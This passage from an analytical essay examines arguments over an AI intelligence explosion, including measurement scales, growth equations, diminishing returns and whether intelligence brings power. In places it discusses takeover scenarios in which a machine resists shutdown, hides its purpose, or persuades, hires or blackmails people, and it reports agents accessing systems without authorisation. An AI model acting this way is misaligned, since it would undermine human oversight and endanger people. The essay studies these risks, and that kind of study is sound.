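Chalmers's second premise still requires the abilities to correlate. We care about an explosion because of how it might affect the capacity to do science, build weapons, take over the world or be happy, and most of these capacities don't amplify themselves. Chalmers calls it a substantive question whether they would rise along with G, and finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that the correlation doesn't have to hold in all possible systems, only in one type that we can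 build. G also needs to correlate only with the ability to create systems that have H, not with H itself. For example, a programmer who is bad at negotiating might still write a program that negotiates well.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a blog summary of Chalmers's argument, calls the existence of a truly general capacity a "red herring" and says that the link between intelligence and power matters more. That seems right, but some problems of measurement remain even if we drop the word "intelligence". Chalmers's first premise compares ratios, and ratios depend on the scale. The natural logarithms of the programming scores 100, 110 and 121 are 4.605, 4.700 and 4.796. On this scale, the second system is 2.07% ahead of the first, but the third is only 2.03% ahead of the second. The premise is therefore false on the logarithmic scale, although the machines are the same.

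Chalmers similarly says that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore requires a measure that fits our ordinary judgments well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. With G and H, we can also avoid the problem by choosing an H that has a natural unit, such as the number of security flaws a system finds in a day. If the premises hold on some scale for G, the prediction about security flaws is the same whichever scale we prefer.

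The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He worried more about the proportionality in his first premise, since each gain in G might bring a smaller gain in the next generation.

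### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, keep the word "intelligence" but define it by what a system does. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in its wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, intelligence is whatever predicts what will happen and steers events towards some outcome. The stock market predicts company share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate.

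Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can score predictions objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey. We might pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened. An honest forecast would then earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (They give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) But she would earn 0.8 on average by claiming to be certain of blue, so this rule rewards her for exaggerating.

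Logarithmic scoring removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the forecaster gave probability p to what happened, her penalty is −log₂ p bits. The last column of this table assumes that the sky really is blue 80% of the time.

| Probability given to blue | Penalty if blue | Penalty if grey | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
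| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The honest forecast now has the lowest average penalty. Other rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the logarithm gives the same total however we divide up the questions. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that when the sky is blue, the ground has a 90% chance of being dry. If the day turns out blue and dry, her penalty is 0.32 bits for the sky and 0.15 for the ground, or 0.47 in total. If we had asked one question about both, she would have given "blue and dry" a probability of 72%, and the penalty would again be 0.47 bits. An average of test scores lacks this property, as we saw when splitting one task into two reversed the order of systems A and B.

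This gives prediction a clear zero and unit, but only for a chosen set of questions. If one forecaster is better at weather and another at share prices, which of them scores higher overall depends on how many questions of each kind we ask, and we can't use the logarithm to decide which things are worth predicting.

Steering differs from prediction because it depends on a destination. Two excellent predictors will tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but two excellent generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it implies that an agent which doesn't waste its opportunities will act as if it had probabilities for what might happen and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it wants each outcome. The theorem doesn't limit what the agent can want. They conclude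 that training can make an AI more accurate without giving it better aims, because observing the world can correct bad predictions but not bad aims. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

The danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from steering, for which they offer no score like the logarithm. To say how well a system steers, we have to name a destination, much as Lawrence has to name a task. Naming one is easy enough in a conflict. If people want to switch a machine off and its goals require it to keep running, we can see which side gets its way. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think we could avoid the danger by building a machine that only predicts, because predicting the physical world well can require designing and carrying out experiments, which is a form of steering.

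### Raising abilities without defining them

Evolution and machine learning have both improved a wide range of abilities by optimising something else, which counts against Cegłowski's doubt that we can maximise something we can't define. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more surviving offspring, and Chalmers points out that it produced human intelligence without any forethought. Developers train language models to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in a text, which reduces the penalty in the table above. The models learned to translate and write computer programs partly because those skills help to predict text. Developers didn't need to define intelligence to do this, just as farmers didn't need to define health to breed hardier sheep.

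This answers the claim that progress has to wait for a definition, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a quantity. A process that optimises something other than intelligence produces whatever abilities happen to help. Natural selection also produced the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain, and most species can't build anything like a submarine.

The example of evolution has another weakness, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised in a response to Chalmers. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so we would find that evolution had produced it even if that had taken extraordinary luck. Chalmers agrees with them that animals such as octopuses, which evolved intelligence separately, are some evidence that it wasn't a fluke. But he now gives the argument from evolution only a secondary role and relies more on the possibility of emulating a human brain.

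Machine learning doesn't have this problem, because researchers also see the experiments that fail. But developers choose what to train partly by looking at benchmarks, which serve as a rough working definition of intelligence. They are therefore aiming at particular abilities, which weakens the evidence for a single underlying ability. This hardly matters to someone who fears a machine with a long list of skills, since developers can keep adding to the list.

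### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Gray said he knew of no place where Bostrom made an argument that depended on equivocation. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim to have found such an argument. They think the claim that we would lose control is true only of general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, so we can't combine the two into a valid argument.

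Müller and Cannon start with an ordinary chess program, which is harmless however well it plays because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They call this stepping outside a "frame", the range of things an agent treats as relevant. A foot soldier works within a frame, looking for good ways to carry out an order, while a general must keep working out what the problem is. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to consider its own off switch couldn't also consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

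Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. The argument for catastrophe assumes that this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but will never arrive at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

The example of the general better supports the other side. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war, so widening the frame changes her plan but not her final goal. AlphaGo+++ could reason about its off switch in the same way, because being off would stop it from winning. Nothing in the example shows why an agent that is good at widening the frame would start to question its final goal.

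Häggström replies that a superintelligence could certainly consider any thought we can, but that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely, for example, to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts Müller and Cannon list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. This is false for an agent that cares only about winning at Go, because "negative utility" then means fewer wins, and the number of wins is among the things held equal. Such an agent's intelligence might therefore lead it to reject the thought.

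He also explains why reflecting on a goal might leave it unchanged. An agent needs some standard to decide whether to replace its goal, and until it does so, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will work out which goal leads to more paperclips, and will usually keep the one it has. It might switch if a more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return. It would then have really changed its goal after reflecting on it, but moral insight would have played no part.

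This reply assumes that no objective morality would motivate every sufficiently intelligent agent. Häggström says such a morality would protect us only if moral truths exist, an intelligent enough agent can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but admits that his defence is somewhat circular unless the combination can be ruled out. Even if all three conditions held, we might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

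Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply their opponents could make, that a machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change. They answer that anyone who relies on this has to argue for it. That is fair, but they also need an argument for their own premise that moral insight is available to any general intelligence and would change what it does. Their main evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. But people also commit elaborate frauds and plan wars of conquest, so even in humans, skill at planning offers little protection against bad goals.

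We can avoid the shift in meaning by putting the same abilities into both premises:

1. People may build a machine so good at planning, hacking, persuasion and AI research that they could not stop it.
2. A machine with those abilities could have goals that conflict with human survival.

The conclusion that such a machine would be an existential risk now follows without using "intelligence" in two senses, or at all. Müller and Cannon's objection becomes a reason to doubt the second premise, because perhaps nothing could have these abilities without also acquiring decent goals. That is a claim about how minds work, and it can be tested against evidence. Gray believes the opposite. One of his five propositions is that empathy and moral restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so a general problem solver would be easier to build without them. He suggests mirror neurons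 as a possible example but offers little other evidence. A machine that learns from human writing might pick up some concern for people along with its other abilities, and neither Gray's guess nor the definition of "intelligence" can settle whether it would.

The new second premise is also weaker than the orthogonality thesis, because it requires only that bad goals are possible, not that any goal can go with any level of ability. That is enough to establish some risk, but not how large the risk is.

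Despite their reassuring conclusion, Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They say that such an AI would not be a general superintelligence. But if the machine in the first premise existed, people would have the same reason to fear it whether or not it was called that. Müller and Cannon end by saying that they may well be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

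### Naming the tasks

Benthall asks for lists of abilities, although he rejects Bostrom's conclusion. He calls the definition of superintelligence "provocative but fuzzy" and points out that an intelligence explosion doesn't require superiority in virtually all domains of interest, because only the domains involved in improving intelligence matter for it. He therefore wants us to name specific tasks and ask how hard it is for a machine to get better at each one. Statistics and computer science can help answer that question, whereas a forecast about intelligence in general is mostly speculation.

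Benthall chooses prediction as his test case. It is useful for almost any goal, and hacking and social manipulation both depend partly on it, since a hacker has to predict how a network will respond and a manipulator has to predict how people will. Benthall argues that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, because it would also need better data and faster hardware. We can ask whether he is right about these diminishing returns without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

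His demand makes the debate harder for both sides. Those who expect catastrophe have to say which abilities a machine would need, and they can't treat success at one as proof of success at the others. Critics can no longer dismiss the whole list by saying that nobody has defined intelligence, because "finds security flaws faster than people can fix them" is clear enough to test. But any list written now may be too short. Humans have power over Russell's chimpanzees partly because of chainsaws and rifles, which require metalworking, and no list of threats based on what chimpanzees can do would have included that.

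## Ceilings and diminishing returns

Once we have named a task, we can ask how well anyone could possibly do it and how much harder each further improvement would be. A ceiling on performance and diminishing returns are separate obstacles to an intelligence explosion, because progress can slow down forever without stopping, or speed up until it hits a limit.

### The best possible player

Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the Legg-Hutter measure, looks for ceilings in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, where a player who always plays perfectly cannot improve. Chess has a ceiling too, since a program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly. That search would take far too long in practice, so programs can only approach perfect play. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build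 a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Hutter's own measure also has a maximum, the score of the uncomputable agent AIXI. At face value this rules out an intelligence explosion, but humans may be very far below the maximum. Hutter doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, though he says he can't rule it out. The game of Go gives some reason to share his doubt. According to Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), AlphaGo Zero went far beyond the best human players after only three days of playing against itself, even though the humans had a vast record of earlier games to learn from. Comparing human players with one another could not have shown how much room for improvement was left.

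Yudkowsky's reply also discusses coin flips, which show that a plateau can have two different causes. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and the flips are independent, no predictor can do better than to give heads a probability of 73% every time. On the logarithmic scoring rule from the last section, this costs an average of 0.84 bits per flip. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula, gives heads a probability of

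(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. It starts with no knowledge of the coin and gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, after which a superintelligence would have almost no advantage over it.

Now suppose the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated forever. Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, with an average loss of about 0.92 bits per flip, and more data doesn't help. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. The rule's scores level off for both this sequence and the biased coin, but a better predictor could improve on them only for this sequence. When an AI system stops improving at something, we can't tell from its scores alone whether a better system could go further.

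### What counts as explosive

Steady progress towards a ceiling can look like an explosion if the scale is changed. Hutter gives a perfect chess program an intelligence of 1, and supposes that at time t we have a program with intelligence t, so intelligence rises steadily until it stops at time 1. If we measure the same progress by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the program scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and the score grows without limit as the program approaches perfection. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that it is a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 should be tiny wherever it occurs on the scale.

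The other scale is better for some purposes. If I is the share of moves that a program gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of moves per mistake. Going from 99% to 99.9% reduces mistakes from one in 100 moves to one in 1,000. In a job with 100 steps where any mistake means failure, that raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. Hutter similarly allows that, among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which survives.

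A simple equation lets us compare different kinds of growth:

dI/dt = I^p

The exponent p describes how much a system's present ability speeds up its further improvement. The results below start from I = 1.

| p | I at time t | I at t = 2 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 | – |

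When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops, even in the top row. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and I becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1). This is called hyperbolic growth. Hutter's article gives an example that originated with the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

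Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal singularity, though he thinks a planet converted into the best possible computer would come close enough. He also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If an AI and everything around it speed up equally, it behaves exactly as before. In noughts and crosses, thinking faster would not make anyone a better player.

The value of p also depends on the scale. Hutter's chess program has p = 0 on his original scale, where it improves steadily. On the other scale its score is 1/(1 − t) (the bottom row of the table), so p = 2. We therefore learn little from the word "explosive" until we connect it to some effect in the world, such as the date on which a machine can first design a working vaccine in a week. A quantity with a natural unit, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, also has a definite p.

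### Brain surgery and childhood

In his talk published on Idle Words, Cegłowski compares AI self-improvement to operating on his own brain. He can't find the part that is good at neurosurgery, improve it, and repeat until he is the greatest neurosurgeon in history, because brains are too interconnected. He suspects that AIs will be too. He adds that a trained neural network has no obvious place to tweak, so we can improve it only by retraining it on more data.

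MIRI replies that this is one obvious way AIs might differ from people. An AI that discovers a faster way to do its arithmetic can patch its own code, restart, and work better. This shows that a machine can edit itself, but the trick works only once, and Cegłowski was asking for a procedure that keeps working. MIRI also mentions that an AI could build a successor, which is a better answer. A surgeon can train better surgeons without opening her own skull, and an AI could likewise improve the way developers train networks without knowing which part of a finished network to adjust. Genewein and colleagues describe existing weak versions of this, such as programs that search for better network designs and AI tools that help design chips.

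Cegłowski also argues that an AI would need a childhood. People take years to learn how the world works, and a young AI would have to learn from people at human speed. He says that more intelligent animals take longer to develop, so we might have to look after an infant AI for decades.

MIRI answers that a machine can absorb many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. The UK's National Health Service deals with roughly 100,000 people every 3.6 hours, so a year of its data would hold about 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. This argument is convincing for anything that happens often enough to be well recorded. It doesn't help with slow processes that nobody has observed yet. If 100,000 people start taking a new drug today, its ten-year effects will still take ten years to appear. The need for a childhood is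 therefore a bigger obstacle in medicine than in mathematics or programming. Once one AI has grown up, though, its owners can copy it along with its memories.

### Benthall's rising resistance

Benthall's objection uses Bostrom's own equation, in which the rate of improvement is effort divided by resistance. The exponential curve depends on resistance staying constant. Benthall lets it rise with intelligence, just as effort does:

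dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I grows, b and d matter less, and the rate approaches a/c. For example, if a is 2 and the other three constants are 1, the rate is 1.5 when I is 1, 1.91 when I is 10, and 1.99 when I is 100. Growth is then almost linear, and Benthall thinks this would make a catastrophe much less likely. Resistance might rise this way because a system would make the easy discoveries first.

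More generally, if effort rises in proportion to I and resistance in proportion to I^q, then p = 1 − q. Benthall's linear growth is the case q = 1, and a smaller q gives faster growth. He doesn't claim to know which is right, and says his argument isn't decisive. Linear growth could also be fast, since I has no unit and one step on Benthall's scale could be as large as the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

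To support his claim that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, he considers four ways it could try:

- It could calculate more accurately, but never more accurately than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It could use better data, but that has to come from the outside world.

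The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't say how far machines are from reaching them. His point about priors fits poorly with the history of AI, because Genewein and colleagues credit much of the progress in search to better priors and shortcuts rather than raw computing power. Benthall could correctly reply that researchers found these by running experiments, which count as data, but an AI with access to a computer can run experiments too. His argument works best against a machine that can't gather data or acquire hardware, but Bostrom's machine has reasons to seek both.

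### Chollet's bottlenecks

In a 2017 essay that Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply, Chollet argues that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He claims that our ability to design AI lies mostly in our shared tools and knowledge, so no one person could build an AI smarter than people, although civilisation as a whole might eventually do it. He concludes that an individual AI won't be able to build a smarter AI either.

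Yudkowsky answers that this requires a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than human civilisation has. Chess and Go programs have already broken that rule, so Chollet needs to explain why AI research is different. One relevant difference is that a Go program can play a huge number of games against itself, and the rules always determine who won. A program that designs AIs has no equally quick and reliable way to test its ideas.

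In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet also says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepts this but disagrees about how much it matters. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster.

This guess assumes that thinking 1,000 times faster would make researchers 50 times faster overall, which requires that they already spend about 98% of their time thinking rather than waiting for computers. If they spend only half their time thinking, their speed will just double, and if they spend 90%, they will be about ten times faster. Yudkowsky expects sped-up researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would reduce the waiting, but he gives no evidence for his figure. Even a tenfold speed-up would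 still fit a decade of AI research into a year.

Chollet points out that feedback loops are common. Better manufacturing robots can build better manufacturing robots, and large empires can afford larger armies, yet neither process has exploded. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop. The examples differ in how large each gain is relative to the one before. If a gain of ten points speeds up research enough to bring another five, which bring another 2.5, and so on, the total approaches 20. If each gain instead brings one that is 20% larger, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for both kinds of case, so showing that AI helps to improve AI isn't enough to predict an explosion.

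Chollet argues that recursively improving systems don't achieve exponential growth in practice, and he cites science as evidence. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and he notes that researchers need ever more training and work in ever narrower fields. MIRI largely concedes this about recent history. But Yudkowsky blames human institutions and the fact that every newborn has to learn everything from scratch, which an AI could avoid by copying what earlier systems knew. He replies to the broader claim that the world economy does grow exponentially.

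The economy is a good counterexample because we can measure it in money, whereas "linear" progress in physics depends on how much we think each discovery counts. Hutter quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, so over the long run it has grown faster than exponentially. Hanson suggests that machine intelligence could bring another jump, with the economy doubling every month or even every week, but two earlier jumps are little to extrapolate from.

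Yudkowsky accepts that the speed of light and the supply of atoms will eventually stop any growth. But he calls it a fallacy to infer that something is harmless because it has a limit, since a supernova's heat is finite and a fireproof suit still wouldn't protect you from it. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* similarly argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited. The supernova analogy is fair up to a point, but unlike the temperature of a supernova, the ceiling on intelligence is unknown.

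### Thorstad's demand for evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the arguments for expecting an intelligence explosion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design things. He also examines Bostrom's claim that people and machines will put a huge amount of skilled effort into improving AI. He finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI could improve quickly without giving evidence that it will. Others, such as the suggestion that we could be one software insight away from an explosion, merely restate the conclusion.

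The charge against Chalmers has less force against his alternative argument, which treats the link between design ability and other abilities as a separate premise. But that argument still requires design ability to amplify itself. Thorstad is right that a vivid description of rapid progress isn't evidence for it. If the arguments for a high p fail, however, we don't know whether p is high or low.

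### The frictions in *From AGI to ASI*

In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues say that AI already speeds up AI research to some degree, for example by helping with programming. But they think the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that there is no historical precedent for predicting how it will go. They list seven frictions that could slow progress beyond the human level, and what might counter each one.

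| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Today's methods | Large neural networks can't reach human breadth | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Huge numbers of artificial researchers |
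| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably judge superhuman work fast enough | AI systems that help with the judging |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Several of the counters assume that AI is already good enough to help. If progress stalled before that point, they wouldn't be available.

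The abstraction friction is the closest to a true ceiling. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with an AI trained only on scientific writing from before Newton, which they think would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If they are right, AI might have to form new concepts from raw observations and test them with physical experiments, which can't run at computer speed. They also mention impressive recent results, including an AI-assisted proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such results show that AI can add to mathematics, but they don't test this barrier well, because a proof needs no new observations of the physical world.

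The evidence that research gets harder comes from Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by about ten a year, so 18 times as many artificial researchers could be running after little more than a year, or after about two years if investment stopped growing.

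Moore's law also gives us a rough value of p for a quantity with a unit. If the 18-fold increase in researchers accompanied about twenty doublings of performance, each doubling was about 16% harder than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would take 16% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a p of about 0.8. But if AIs did all the research and better chips let us run proportionally more of them, every doubling of performance would also double the workforce, and the next doubling would take 42% less time. That corresponds to a p of about 1.8, so growth would be explosive even though the research keeps getting harder.

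This calculation counts only thinking. For growth to stay explosive, ten times as many AI researchers would have to get at least 1.6 times as much done. That may be easy when the work is mostly programming. But chips come from factories, and if a factory takes two years to build however clever its designers are, most of the additional researchers will be waiting for it, and a 1.6-fold increase may be impossible. Diminishing returns on ideas are therefore a weaker obstacle to an explosion than the physical steps that more thinking can't speed up.

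Genewein and colleagues expect hyperbolic growth in any finite system to flatten into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when. Early measurements may not reveal this either. If the growth rate is I²(1 − I/1000), for example, the ceiling is 1,000, but when I reaches 10, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. Someone measuring progress at that point could hardly tell the two curves apart.

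A ceiling on what one AI can do would also not limit how many copies people can run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Millions of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer, each working much faster than a person, could still do far more than any human organisation.

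## Whether more intelligence brings more power

A machine could become far more intelligent than people and still fail to achieve its goals. Cegłowski argues this with a series of examples in his talk on Idle Words, and the argument could succeed even if he is wrong about whether intelligence can be defined or has a ceiling. An intelligence explosion would produce a superb designer of machines, but catastrophe also requires that nobody can stop that designer. MIRI accepts that its case depends on a link between ability and power, and answers the examples one by one.

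### Cats, emus and castaways

Cegłowski argues that understanding an opponent doesn't give you control over it. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his whole career studying what motivates cats and still be unable to make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski thinks an AI would start out in the same position, because it would sit on a server without a body and have to "talk to people to get what it wants". He adds that a much smarter mind might not even understand us, just as we can't think like a cat.

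MIRI replies that an internet connection can replace a body. Software can already trade shares, send emails and rent computers, and an AI that needed a cat in a carrier could hire someone to put it there. Hawking could also have asked someone, so the example mostly shows how much a mind can do through other people. But other people can refuse. Many would catch a cat for money, but few would knowingly help destroy humanity, so a hostile machine would have to hide its purpose.

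A mind on a server can also act without talking to people. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had accessed external computer systems without authorisation.

Cegłowski uses the example of Einstein's cat to strengthen the argument. He says that Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular, would also have to use brute force on an unwilling cat, and that the cat might do quite well. His point is that force decides some contests, and intelligence doesn't help with those. MIRI answers that with enough time you could train the cat by rewarding it. People are also easier to influence than cats, because we cooperate and act on abstract ideas, so a machine could persuade, hire or blackmail us using only text.

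Cat owners do get their cats to the vet, usually by shutting the door first and choosing the right moment. Planning reduces how much force they need, though they still need some. They also hold back because they don't want to hurt the cat, and a machine that was indifferent to us would not have that reason for restraint.

Cegłowski's next example is meant to show that even an organised group with advanced technology can fail against less intelligent creatures. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The emus scattered and avoided pitched battles, and in Cegłowski's telling they won. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the side that adapts. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also found a way to make male mosquitoes have only sons, who pass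 on the same trait, which could eventually wipe out a population.

Humans haven't wiped out rats or mosquitoes, though, and MIRI admits that our dominance over other species is imperfect. The emus' survival is therefore a fair reply to anyone who thinks a smarter opponent could easily exterminate us. But an existential catastrophe doesn't require extermination. Humans could survive and still lose control of their future, just as the emus survived the machine guns but can't control how much of Australia becomes farmland.

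The last example comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American sitcom about castaways. One of them, the Professor, is among the greatest minds of his time and can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Similarly, Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. He concludes that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to any single mind.

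MIRI replies that an AI would soon be many minds. Each server in a rack could run a mind as capable as Einstein's, all of them could share whatever one had learned, and they would start with everything people have written down. Like castaways, though, they would still have no mine or chip factory. An AI with internet access could order chips, but it would then depend on the people who run the factories. Even a hostile AI would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could do without them, so its need for a civilisation might delay a catastrophe without preventing one.

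### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a more careful version of the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They agree with Kelly that intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, but they think the important property is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". People today differ little biologically from our distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let us alter the planet's climate.

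Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of superintelligence into two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. They expect capabilities to keep rising, so they think people have to intervene at one of these steps. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that we can keep power from a very capable system, and concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on limiting its power. Operators could, for example, give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast, Kapoor thinks that even capable systems gain power in the real world only through human and institutional choices.

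Human history shows that people can become more powerful without better brains. But someone had to invent the tools they used, so better thinking may still add to power. If technology is the source of our power, a machine much better at inventing technology could produce a great deal of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people would use the inventions and the machine. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But they also note that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play its recommended moves. Such a team is strong only while the program cooperates. Comparing AI with people who have its help therefore assumes that people control the AI, which is the point in dispute.

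The AI Futures Project, which expects a rapid intelligence explosion, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It borrows from a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. There is no good answer to whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, we may not be able to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

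This is a good reply to the claim that "superintelligence" has no meaning, and it resembles Russell's reply about chimpanzees. It is a poor reply to the claim about power, because a smaller thing can control a much larger one, as a pilot does a jumbo jet.

The AI Futures Project has a better answer on how quickly people will hand power to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace, whatever cautious hospitals and courts do. It cites another study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this mostly bypassed their institutions.

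In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss arms races between companies but leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but armed forces are among the institutions most likely to give a machine physical power.

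### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that evidence could refute. They think that in many areas, people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining mistakes are due to chance. Chess is different because it rewards fast calculation. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both abilities matter to Bostrom's argument, since strategising and social manipulation are on his list of superpowers.

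*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the rise in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

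| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
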